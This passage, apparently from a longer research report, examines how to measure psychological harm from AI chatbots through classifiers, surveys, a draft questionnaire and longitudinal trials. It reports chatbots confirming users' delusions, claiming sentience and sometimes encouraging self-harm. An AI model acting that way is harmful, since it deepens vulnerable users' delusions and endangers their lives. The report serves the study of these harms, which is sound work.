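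Classifiers also have trouble with fiction. Anthropic instructed its model to ignore role play that the user understands to be role play, and the Stanford-led team went through many rounds of revision to help its model tell role play from sincere statements. Without such a rule, a classifier would flag people who are writing novels. But a classifier that ignored fiction would have missed how the trouble started for one of the 19 people in the Stanford-led study, who began by using a chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

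Flags stop when someone stops using a chatbot, whether they recovered, switched to another company's product or went into hospital. If a company flags 1,000 people in March and only 300 of them again in April, it can't conclude that the other 700 are better. A follow-up study also loses people, but its researchers can try to contact them.

### Judging months instead of messages

Harm can also build up without a single unsafe message. Morrin's examples are compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and a narrowing of attention around the chatbot. Most safety tests grade only a chatbot's last reply in a short, scripted exchange. Newer tests often have five turns, and one designed around psychosis has 12, but harmful spirals may involve hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Morrin compares grading only the output to aiming alcohol programmes only at people who are already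 jaundiced.

Morrin argues that researchers should assess the whole dialogue, recording when a chatbot first confirms a delusion, whether it later challenges the belief, and how many turns pass before the first sign of danger. Researchers would also ask people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue, and then find out how they slept.

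There is some evidence that chatbots can behave worse in long conversations. In a test with conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer acceptable replies as the conversation went on, according to Morrin's account of OpenAI's results. The October version was more stable. The results don't show how many users come to harm in long conversations.

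Monitoring has the same weakness as short tests if it judges each conversation alone. Anthropic judged conversations this way in its December study, and acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. Suppose Nadia has 150 conversations in six months and a classifier correctly rates each one as showing mild reliance. The classifier would flag none of them, but someone who read all 150 in order might well worry about her.

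A company that looked at users over time could also use information other than their words, such as when they send messages. It could see that Nadia's last message of the night had moved from half past ten to midnight, which would be better evidence about her sleep than most of what she types. But this check would also pick out people who had started a late shift or had a baby, and many users would reasonably object to a company tracking their habits so closely.

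OpenAI now gives ChatGPT "safety summaries" of relevant context from earlier conversations. In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Over more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. These results are promising for acute danger, but to help someone like Nadia, a summary would have to include details that seem harmless on their own.

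### Could donated chats show what classifiers miss?

Researchers could measure a classifier's sensitivity by running it on the chats of people who were harmed and counting how many it flagged. The Stanford-led collection of 4,761 conversations is the obvious place to start. Its contributors answered a public survey, came through The Human Line Project or followed a journalist's suggestion.

Most of these people would probably have been easy to find. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Suicidal thoughts were far rarer, appearing in only the 69 confirmed messages. A random 1% sample would have included fewer than one of these on average, so a company that samples messages could easily miss a person in crisis. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested other sources of help in 56.4% of these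 cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%.

The study also found that conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Its lead author, Jared Moore, told Harrison Dupré that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals (*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, 2026). His caution is sensible because the study has no comparison group. Romantic messages may prolong a conversation, or people who are already attached to a chatbot may write such messages and also talk longer.

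The collection would be too easy a test of a classifier's sensitivity. The researchers left out chats that showed no evidence of delusions, which made sense in a study of delusional spirals but removed the cases a classifier would be most likely to miss. The people who donated chats had also recognised the harm themselves or had relatives who did. Even for people like them, 19 is too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. If a classifier flagged 17 of the 19, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 67% to 99%.

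Measuring specificity would require chats from similar people who had not come to harm. The researchers warn that many of the behaviours on their list also occur in ordinary conversations, so nobody should use the list to decide which users are delusional.

A better test would recruit people based on what had happened in their lives, regardless of what their chats contained. Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases and invite patients to donate their transcripts, which researchers could link to later health outcomes with the patients' consent. About 140 such people would be enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, although those who agreed to donate might still be unrepresentative.

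At that sensitivity, the classifier would miss about 14 of the 140. Researchers could check those chats for warning signs that a better classifier might have caught. If a chat contained none, the company could have learned of the harm only from outside the conversation, for example by asking the user.

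## What do user surveys find, and how should they ask?

Researchers have often asked AI users how they use chatbots and how they feel, but have seldom asked whether a chatbot has harmed them. A survey of use might show that a third of young people have an AI companion, and a survey of well-being might show that these users are lonelier than their classmates. Neither would show how many have lost sleep or friends since they started using one.

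### How many people turn to AI for company or support?

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes an online survey that the polling company Gallup ran with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) covers a similar survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation.

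Other surveys were about emotional support. *One in five young people rely on chatbots for health advice* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports on work by RAND, an American research institute, and *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a very large survey of English schools. For adults, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study by Israeli psychologists. A Russian-language article, *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026), gives the study's sample and method. *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* (Mental Health UK) reports on a British poll that the charity commissioned in late 2025.

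| Survey | Who took part | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Gault) | Over 16,000 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Asked AI for advice | 68% |
| | | Used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Young Life (Crossmap News) | Adolescents and young adults in 11 countries | Have an AI companion | Over a third |
| RAND (Health Tech World) | Young people, November 2025 | Used chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
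| English schools (Dolan) | Over 24,000 secondary students | Used AI chatbots for mental health support | 2.7% |
| Israeli adults (NEWSru.co.il) | 584 people aged 18–70 who had used generative AI in the past year | Had ever asked AI for emotional support, coping advice or mental health help | 29.3% |
| British adults (Mental Health UK) | 2,000 people aged 16 and over | Used a chatbot, regularly or occasionally, to support their mental health or wellbeing | 37% |

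Age and country must explain some of the spread, but so must the wording of the questions. A student who asks ChatGPT how to make up with a friend has asked for advice, possibly while sad, but might never call it mental health support. The Israeli study counted anyone who had done it even once, and left out people who don't use AI. The word "companion" is ambiguous too. Gault describes the same 33% both as people who used AI as a companion and as people who had an AI companion, and someone who chats to ChatGPT when bored might agree only with the first description.

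Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer. RAND's figure rose from about 13% in early 2025 to 19% by November, which probably reflects a real change in behaviour.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship can vary widely with the method, even within one group. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described their relationship with their chatbot in their own words. Of the 237 who shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that software classified as companionship.

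The last figure may be too high, because some of those conversations were role play and people who share their chats may be unusual. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's figure of 47.8% among people who had not chosen companionship as their main use. But the 11.8% and 51.0% figures came from the same people on the same form, so a survey of only self-declared companion users would miss most of those who call a chatbot their friend.

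### Are people who confide in AI worse off?

Surveys generally find poorer well-being among people who use AI for companionship, support or health questions. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend. In an Israeli study, 47% of participants in severe distress had turned to AI for support, compared with 29.3% of all participants. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults, in which those who asked AI about their health had 52% higher odds of screening positive for anxiety and 46% higher odds for depression.

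If 30% of the other young adults had screened positive for anxiety, 52% higher odds would mean a rate of about 39% among those who asked AI, a smaller increase than the odds may suggest. That would still be a large difference, but anxious people have more symptoms to ask about, and the researchers don't claim that AI caused the anxiety. Gallup's researchers are equally careful not to claim that AI causes loneliness.

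Access to care also complicates the comparison. In a survey for the British charity Mind, 18% of people who had used chatbots instead of formal support said they couldn't get formal support. Their distress may come partly from going without treatment, so researchers should compare them with other people who went without it.

Zhang and colleagues found that changing the question can even reverse the result. People who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher well-being, while those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than others who used it just as intensively. The intensity measure included pride in using chatbots, so it may partly have picked up enthusiasm. When the researchers identified companionship users by their stated main reason for using chatbots, the gap in well-being between them and other users was wider among heavier users. The other two measures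 of companionship showed no clear pattern like this. The survey can't show whether companionship use or low well-being came first.

### What happens when a survey asks about harm?

Only two of the surveys discussed here asked users directly whether AI had harmed them. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 7 of 115 respondents (6.1%) reported harm or negative outcomes from AI advice or information. With so few people, the true rate could be from about 3% to 12%. The survey used one general question, the type that missed many problems in the meditation studies. The question was also about bad information, so someone whose friendships had faded would have had little reason to answer yes.

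Mental Health UK's poll named specific harms. It also covered benefits, and 66% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health found them beneficial. Among the same people, about 740 of the 2,000:

- 11% blamed a chatbot for bringing on psychotic symptoms, such as delusions, or making them worse.
- 11% had received harmful information about suicide.
- 9% said that using a chatbot had led them to harm themselves or think about suicide.
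- 11% felt more anxious or depressed as a result.

If the first figure is right, chatbots have triggered or worsened psychosis in about one British adult in 25. People who use chatbots for their mental health are more likely to be ill already, and some may have used "delusions" loosely. But the four rates are, oddly, almost the same. Anxiety and depression are far more common than psychosis, so a product that worsened all of them should produce many more reports of feeling anxious or depressed. We would expect such similar rates if some people had ticked boxes without reading them.

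The poll still gives good reason to investigate, because it's unlikely that everyone who reported a chatbot making them suicidal answered carelessly. But we can't use it to estimate how many real cases there are.

### How careless answers swamp a rare harm

Suppose 100,000 people answer a question about a harm that has affected 0.07% of them, the share of weekly ChatGPT users in whom OpenAI saw possible signs of psychosis or mania. If every affected person says yes and 1% of the others tick the box by mistake, the survey gets

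70 true answers + 999 false answers = 1,069 positive answers,

and about 93% of them are false. The survey would put the rate at 1.07%, some 15 times too high. A larger sample would not help, because the false answers would grow with it.

The same carelessness hardly matters for common problems. If 12% of people really slept worse and 1% of the rest reported it by mistake, the survey would show 12.9%, and only about 7% of the positive answers would be false. A survey can therefore give a reliable estimate for lost sleep and a useless one for psychosis, even if the same people answered both questions.

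Researchers can estimate how often people wrongly answer yes by including a question nobody can truthfully say yes to, such as whether they have used a chatbot that doesn't exist. If 1% say they have, then a harm reported by about 1% of respondents or fewer is weak evidence that the harm occurred. Subtracting that 1% from the reported rate doesn't solve the problem for very rare harms. Reliably telling 1.07% from 1.00% would take more than 300,000 respondents, and would work only if people made mistakes equally often on both questions.

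Asking about the harm twice, in different words and on different pages, can screen out more mistaken answers. If mistakes were independent, only about ten of the 99,930 unaffected people would answer yes both times, so most people who did would be true cases. But someone who ticks every box will also answer yes both times. Including both a "better" and a "worse" answer helps identify these people, since nobody can sleep both much more and much less than they used to.

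For severe harms, an interviewer should then talk to everyone who answered yes. If interviewers recognised 90% of true cases and wrongly confirmed 5% of false ones, 63 true cases and 50 false ones would remain from the original 1,069. That is too many false cases for a precise count, but more than half of the remaining cases would be real.

### A specimen questionnaire

The meditation studies suggest that surveys should name specific problems and ask separately how long they lasted and what effects they had. This draft questionnaire does this for AI users. People who have never used a chatbot can also answer the first four questions and the last two, so they can serve as a comparison group.

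| | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What has changed in your life over the past six months, for better or worse? | Own words |
| 2 | Compared with six months ago, how much do you sleep on a typical night? | Much less, a little less, about the same, a little more, much more |
| 3 | Compared with six months ago, how often do you see friends or relatives in person? | Much less often to much more often |
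| 4 | Compared with six months ago, how well do you cope with everyday problems? | Much worse to much better |
| 5 | In the past month, how often did you mean to stop using an AI chatbot for the day but carry on? | Never, once or twice, every week, most days |
| 6 | Has talking to an AI chatbot changed an important belief of yours? | Yes, no, not sure. If yes: what changed, and what do people close to you think of it? |
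| 7 | Think of the biggest decision you made with a chatbot's help. How do you feel about it now? | Glad, mixed feelings, regret it, made no such decision |
| 8 | The last time you couldn't use your usual chatbot for a day or more, how did you feel? | Relieved, no different, slightly annoyed, upset, unable to cope, it hasn't happened |
| 9 | Compared with six months ago, how easily do you manage your work or studies, your relationships and looking after yourself? | A separate answer for each, from much less easily to much more easily |
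| 10 | For each change you reported: how long has it lasted, do you welcome it, and what do you think caused it? | Number of weeks; yes, no or mixed; work or study, health, family, an AI chatbot, something else, don't know |

Nadia would answer that she sleeps much less, sees her friends less often and copes rather better. She would blame her new job for the lost sleep. The form still records the change, so researchers can check whether people who use chatbots at night have lost more sleep than similar people who don't.

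The open question comes first so that the later ones can't influence the answer. Chatbots don't come up until question 5, because people who expect a survey about harm from AI may start to see it where there is none. The invitation should also be neutral. A survey on "living with technology" would attract a more typical group of people than one on "the dangers of AI companions", which would attract people who had been harmed by them.

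Several questions let users report good outcomes as well as bad ones. A user may be glad about a decision a chatbot helped with, and someone who sleeps less because of a new baby may welcome the change overall. Question 6 also lets users report that a belief has improved, but its follow-up is meant to detect delusions. A man who is certain he has made a historic discovery won't report a delusion, but he may well report that his wife disagrees with him.

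These questions need testing before anyone uses them to count harm. Researchers could ask about 20 users to explain each question in their own words, which would show whether "cope" or "important belief" means different things to different people. They could then interview a larger group to see what the form had missed. If the form also covered suicidal thoughts, someone would need to be ready to help respondents who reported them.

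### What self-report misses

The six-month comparisons depend on memory, and Nadia may not remember that she used to sleep seven and a half hours. People are better at describing last week than at comparing it with a week in January. The most reliable solution is to ask the same people repeatedly, as follow-up studies do.

The effect of embarrassment on survey answers is harder to measure. Some of the Character.AI users who described a chatbot as a friend or partner may have been reluctant to choose "companionship" from a list, though others may have used it more for entertainment. Questions about behaviour, such as how often someone stayed up later than they meant to, are less awkward to answer truthfully than questions about whether they depend on a chatbot.

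Leaving out former users can badly distort a survey. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, recruited 270 adults in 29 countries who regularly used ChatGPT for support in April 2024. That suited a study of regular users' experiences, but it excluded anyone who had tried ChatGPT for support, felt worse and stopped.

Suppose 1,000 people try an AI companion and it harms 100 of them. If 60 of the harmed people quit, along with 180 of the other 900, the remaining 760 users include 40 who were harmed. A perfect survey of current users would find a harm rate of about 5%, when the true rate was 10%. The Israeli researchers accepted anyone who had used generative AI in the past year, which would include people who had recently quit. Asking whether people have ever used an AI companion would include more of them.

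Some people, such as those in the middle of a psychotic episode, may be unable to answer a survey, so researchers would have to ask someone who knows them.

### Should researchers ask relatives and friends?

Relatives seem to notice different things from users. Morrin and colleagues found that 48% of reports from relatives and others described a broken relationship, compared with 19% of reports from affected people. Affected people more often described compulsive use (21% against 4%), depression (11% against 2%) and a chatbot that had encouraged harm (21% against 1%). Relatives can see that a user has stopped talking to them, but they may not know what the chatbot tells the user.

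These reports mostly covered different cases, so they don't show what a relative and a user would each have reported about the same person. The form for relatives was also far from neutral. It asked how the person's behaviour or emotions had changed "after connecting with the AI", then listed harms to tick but no benefits. That is reasonable for a support group, but a survey of ordinary users would need different wording.

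In a better design, researchers would ask each participant to name someone who knows them well, then put questions 2, 3 and 9 to both people. If Nadia reported seeing her friends as often as ever and her friend disagreed, an interviewer could follow up. Participants would have to consent, and researchers shouldn't tell the person named anything the participant said about their chatbot. The design would work worst for people with nobody to name. In Gallup's survey, around 7% of young people did not report any strong in-person friendships, and they may be among the people researchers most need to hear about.

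Surveys can also ask professionals, but their answers are easy to misread. *Therapists warn of dangers as children turn to AI*, from the British counselling association BACP, reports that 19% of therapists knew of children receiving harmful mental health advice. The share of children who received such advice could be far smaller. If each therapist saw 21 children and 1% of children had received such advice, about 19% of therapists would have seen at least one of them.

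### Who should ask the questions?

Independent survey panels can reach former users and people who have never used a chatbot, and participants have no reason to please the company. But many panel members answer surveys for money, and some rush through them.

A company could put the questions inside the product instead and, with users' consent, compare their answers with how they use the chatbot. However, this survey would reach only current users, and a careless design would reach the heaviest users too often. Suppose 20% of users open the app once a day and the rest open it once a week. If the survey appears in a random sample of visits, 64% of the invitations will go to the daily users. The company should choose accounts at random rather than visits, and email people who have stopped using the product.

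Users may also answer differently when the company asks. Someone who loves an AI companion might play down a problem for fear that the company would change or remove the companion, much as a student might avoid complaining to a meditation teacher.

A human interviewer can ask what someone means by "worse" and notice inconsistent answers. But half-hour interviews with the 1,069 people who answered yes in the earlier example would take about 535 hours, and interviewing all 100,000 respondents would take 50,000 hours.

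An AI interviewer could ask everyone follow-up questions for much less money than a human interviewer. Some people might also find it easier to tell a machine than a person that they are in love with a chatbot. But a model that tends to agree with people could accept a delusional account without probing it, or lead an anxious person to report a harm they hadn't experienced. Users who believe that chatbots are conscious might also want to protect them when answering. At the very least, the interviewer should be a different product from the one under study, ask the main questions word for word, and leave the final judgement of severe cases to a clinician.

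Nobody seems to have asked AI users the same questions about harm in all four ways. The closest tests come from medicine, and their results differ. The people with chronic pain reported more in private journals than in front of a group, but some psychiatric patients told an interviewer about problems they had left off a checklist. Privacy evidently helps people report problems, and a careful interviewer can too.

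A fairly simple experiment could compare these methods directly. Researchers would draw one random sample of current and former users and randomly assign each person to a panel-style web form, a message from the company, a human interviewer or an AI interviewer. If one method found worse sleep in 10% of people and another found it in 15%, about 700 respondents per group would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Clinicians would also need to re-interview some people from every group, including some who had reported nothing, because the method with the highest count could be the one that produces the most false reports.

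## What do follow-up studies show about delayed harm?

Asking Nadia about her sleep in both January and July relies less on her memory than a single survey does, and it shows whether the short sleep or the assistant came first. If she was already sleeping six hours before she started using the assistant, it can't have caused her to lose the other ninety minutes. Asking twice also separates changes from long-standing habits. Someone who has always seen friends once a month may look isolated in a single survey, but a second would show that nothing had changed.

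A study that ends on the first afternoon can overstate harms that fade within days and miss harms that take weeks to appear.

### A year on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and later invited them to take a second survey. Of these, 439 (37.1%) took it, an average of 362.5 days after the first. Both surveys covered well-being and three kinds of engagement: how large a part chatbots played in daily life (intensity), whether people used them for company, and how much they confided in them.

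Many people's use became more personal over the year. Of the 331 who returned and still used chatbots, 173 had described the relationship in terms of companionship at the start, and 217 did at follow-up. People who began with intense use also tended to confide in chatbots more a year later, even after the researchers controlled for how much they had confided at the start. This fits Wei's idea of relational drift.

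Sustained engagement was weakly associated with lower well-being. After the researchers accounted for initial well-being and later engagement, engagement at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. The link was indirect. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to stay that way, and people who were heavily engaged at follow-up tended to feel worse. For intensity, this indirect link was −0.03, meaning that one standard deviation more intensity at the start predicted well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later by this route.

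Zhang and colleagues also tested whether chatbots might be displacing human company. At follow-up, one extra standard deviation of intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less time spent with people in person. One extra standard deviation of time in person went with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through human contact:

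0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02.

The paper's figures don't support its summary, which describes reduced human contact as the main explanation for lower well-being. The total link was about 0.08, and 0.06 remained after the researchers accounted for time in person. Human contact therefore explains roughly a quarter of the link, although the remaining 0.06 was not statistically significant.

The order of events is also unclear, because the researchers did not ask about time spent with people in person until the second survey. Someone whose closest friend moved away might feel worse and then talk to chatbots more, which would produce the same figures. By the first survey, everyone had used Character.AI for over a month, and half had used it for more than a year. Any early harm would already have lowered the well-being measured in that survey, and people who had a bad first week may have quit before the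 researchers could include them.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) could look more closely at whether chatbot use comes before loneliness or after it. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. The results depended on the measure. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted more loneliness later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Chatbot use could both contribute to loneliness and result from it, but Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

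### Trials that assign people to a chatbot

Random assignment keeps lonely people from distorting a comparison by choosing companions more often. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned people to nine ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The researchers asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day, and the 981 people in the final analysis averaged 5.3 minutes.

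The differences between these groups were small. After adjustment for time spent, people assigned personal topics finished 0.03 points lonelier (on a scale from 1 to 4) and 0.06 points less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (on a scale from 1 to 5) than people who chose their own topics. People who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed.

More worryingly, each extra standard deviation of daily use was associated with 0.03 points more loneliness, 0.10 points more dependence and 0.05 points less socialising, on a scale from 0 to 5. But the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so people who became lonelier during the month may have talked for longer as a result.

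Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how participants would have changed over four weeks without it. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month and so did socialising, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both. They also first measured dependence after a week of use, so anyone who became attached in the first few days would have started with a high score and might have shown no increase.

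*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did include a group that used no chatbot for the study. The researchers assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. However, with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison of final scores would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is much larger than any difference in Fang's trial.

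One of Guingrich and Graziano's main measures, "magnitude of social impact," did not distinguish good effects from bad ones. A participant who thought the chatbot had badly damaged their friendships got the same score as one who thought it had greatly improved them. People who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported a larger impact, but that alone doesn't show they were harmed. A study of harm needs the separate score Guingrich and Graziano kept, which recorded whether the effect was good or bad.

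#### An effect that faded and one that took a month

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to nine groups for a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, with varying instructions to the model, and the ninth talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who talked about hobbies.

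Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of well-being (95% interval: 0.03 to 0.15 lower). By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02 (interval: 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). Anyone who measured well-being only on the first day might have concluded that AI advice does harm. Part of the early gap may have arisen because people enjoy talking about their hobbies.

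The trial is good evidence against a large, common harm from one conversation of this kind. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers ran a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without the filter, 22 participants would have received at least one such reply. The hobby group also talked to GPT-4o, so the trial could not detect a harm that comes from talking to a chatbot regardless of the topic.

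In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern over a month of conversations. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they made it act warmer and more interested in a relationship with some people and colder with others. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or government policy.

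The model's warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health (estimated difference 0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05). But people who discussed their emotional lives finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who debated policy. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, Kirk and colleagues found no such gap a month later, so a one-day experiment would probably have missed the difference.

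The gap may reflect a benefit that people who discussed their feelings missed out on, rather than harm from those conversations. Compared with people who had talked to the AI only once, those who debated policy for a month had better emotional health, while those who discussed their feelings were about the same. This explanation is tentative because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

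Attachment and enjoyment also followed different trends over the month. In the first session, people rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only four points. Meanwhile, people became sadder about their conversations ending, especially in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. This sadness rose faster with the warmer models.

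The trial also gave participants a "Report Harm" button in every conversation, but they used it only for technical problems. Their growing attachment to the AI appeared in their answers to the weekly questions. Consistent with this, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end of the study. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people in another study who had talked to it only once, although people were not randomly assigned to the two studies. Sadness or a goodbye at the end of a study isn't necessarily a sign of harm, but a company that relied on the button would have missed the attachment.

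#### Compared with what?

A trial's result also depends on what the comparison group does. In a study of first-year students, texting a fellow student every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. The researchers caution in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* that this doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier, and the chatbot appeared to ease negative mood. The students with human partners had also met them briefly beforehand, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The same review describes a six-week study in which college students assigned a wellness companion had better well-being at the end than students who weren't assigned one.

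An AI companion could easily be better than nothing but worse than a friend. If Nadia talks to the assistant on evenings when she would otherwise have gone to her weekly dinner, the dinner is the right comparison.

These trials lasted between one conversation and six weeks, while the median length of use in the Human Line Project's accounts was 12 months. Even four weeks may be barely long enough for a relationship to form. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 companion users talk to an unfamiliar chatbot once a week. They did not begin to see it much as they saw their own companion until the third week. Use was also modest. The heaviest user in Fang's trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for most of the night.

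### Before and after joining a Replika forum

Old social media posts let researchers cover a longer period without waiting for it to pass. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, found Reddit users who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep". They collected everything these users posted in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. The study is a quasi-experiment, meaning that the researchers did not assign anyone to use or avoid Replika but tried to build the kind of comparison a trial would provide.

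They began by matching Replika users with similar people. They estimated each person's probability of being a Replika user, called a propensity score, from the person's activity, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress. The researchers then sorted the scores into 100 bands and compared people only within the same band, dropping bands that had too few people. This left 1,984 Replika users and three comparison groups, each with between 5,657 and 6,770 people. One group had posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, one about voice assistants, and one about neither. People in the last group had no natural starting date, so the researchers gave each an arbitrary one.

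The next step was to compare changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change in Replika users − change in matched non-users.

Suppose lonely posts rose from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% in the comparison group. The estimated effect would be 1 minus 0.4, or 0.6 percentage points. This subtraction removes lasting differences between the groups, such as a lonelier temperament in one of them, and the effects of events that affected both equally.

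By this method, the share of posts that software classed as lonely rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points relative to the comparison groups. The share classed as suicidal rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points. Depressive language also increased relative to all three groups.

The loneliness result looks less alarming given the changes the paper reports within each group. Lonely language barely changed among the Replika users (0.03) but fell in all three comparison groups (by 0.30 to 0.47). The estimated harm therefore depends largely on assuming that Replika users would also have become less lonely without the app. Suicidal language increased among Replika users (0.12) while falling in the other groups, so that result is stronger evidence of harm.

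A crisis that begins just before someone downloads a companion chatbot can still bias this method's results. One of the 18 users Yuan and colleagues interviewed had lost a partner and then set up a chatbot character that resembled her. A bereaved person's posts may well become more despairing that year with or without a chatbot. The groups had followed similar trends beforehand, but that can't rule out a new crisis in one of them.

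The dates and measurements are also imprecise. Someone may use Replika for months before posting about it. The classifiers measured only language, and a person who joins a forum for lonely people may write about loneliness more without feeling lonelier. The findings justify asking new users of AI companions about suicidal thoughts, but they are weak evidence that Replika caused such thoughts.

### The people who disappear

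Losing participants, or attrition, can bias a study in either direction. People who were badly harmed by a chatbot may not want to answer more questions about it, which would make the harm look rarer. People who got bored after two days may also drop out, and since they were probably unharmed, their absence would make the harm look more common. If both groups drop out at the same rate, the result may be about right, but nobody can tell whether they did from the remaining participants.

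| Study | Started | Followed to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, one year | 1,182 | 439 (37%) |
| Fang and colleagues, four weeks | 2,539 | 981 (39%) |
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | 1,996 | 1,820 (91%) |
| Luettgau and colleagues, two to three weeks | 2,302 | 2,190 (95%) |

The size of the loss limits how wrong a harm rate can be:

true rate = share followed × their rate + share lost × their rate.

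The next table applies the formula to a hypothetical case in which 50 of the 981 people in Fang's final analysis had become clearly worse. It also applies the formula to the advice trial, where about 7% of people (roughly 153) got worse on a symptom scale.

| If the missing people got worse... | Rate in Fang's trial | Rate in the advice trial |
|---|---|---|
| never | 2.0% | 6.6% |
| as often as the others | 5.1% | 7.0% |
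| twice as often | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| every time | 63.3% | 11.5% |

The assumption in the last row is absurd for Fang's trial, but the one in the third row is quite possible and would raise the rate by more than half. The third row's assumption hardly changes the rate in the advice trial.

Fang's rules for the final analysis made the problem worse by excluding anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row or took more than 72 hours to return a survey. This makes sense in a study of daily use, but someone who found the conversations upsetting and stopped for three days would be excluded along with people who forgot.

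Most of the losses in the Character.AI study occurred because participants were no longer active on Prolific, the site through which the researchers had recruited them. This was true of 59.5% of the original participants, or about 704 people, by the time of the second survey. Of the about 478 who remained, 439 (92%) took part. People leave a survey site for many reasons unrelated to chatbots, but a personal crisis could also be a reason.

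The people who returned were still not typical. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each extra standard deviation of intensity at the start, so the study lost many of the heaviest users. Happier people were also less likely to return. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second. If the first average includes people who later dropped out, some of that fall reflects who came back. Without a group of non-users, the study cannot show that chatbots caused any of it.

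Zhang and colleagues tried to adjust for this with a Heckman correction. They first used each person's answers in the first survey and the number of tasks they had completed on Prolific to estimate their chance of returning. For their analysis of well-being, they then converted that chance into the inverse Mills ratio, which is higher for people who were less likely to return. A person with a 20% chance of returning gets about 1.40, and one with a 70% chance gets about 0.50. Including this ratio in the model shows whether unlikely returners differ from likely ones, and adjusts the results for any difference.

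The correction can account for some unmeasured reasons for leaving, but only if they follow the statistical pattern the method assumes. It works better with a variable that affects whether people return but not how they feel, and experience on Prolific is a reasonable candidate. Even with the correction, the researchers can't know what happened to 743 people after their first survey, and they acknowledge that some bias may remain.

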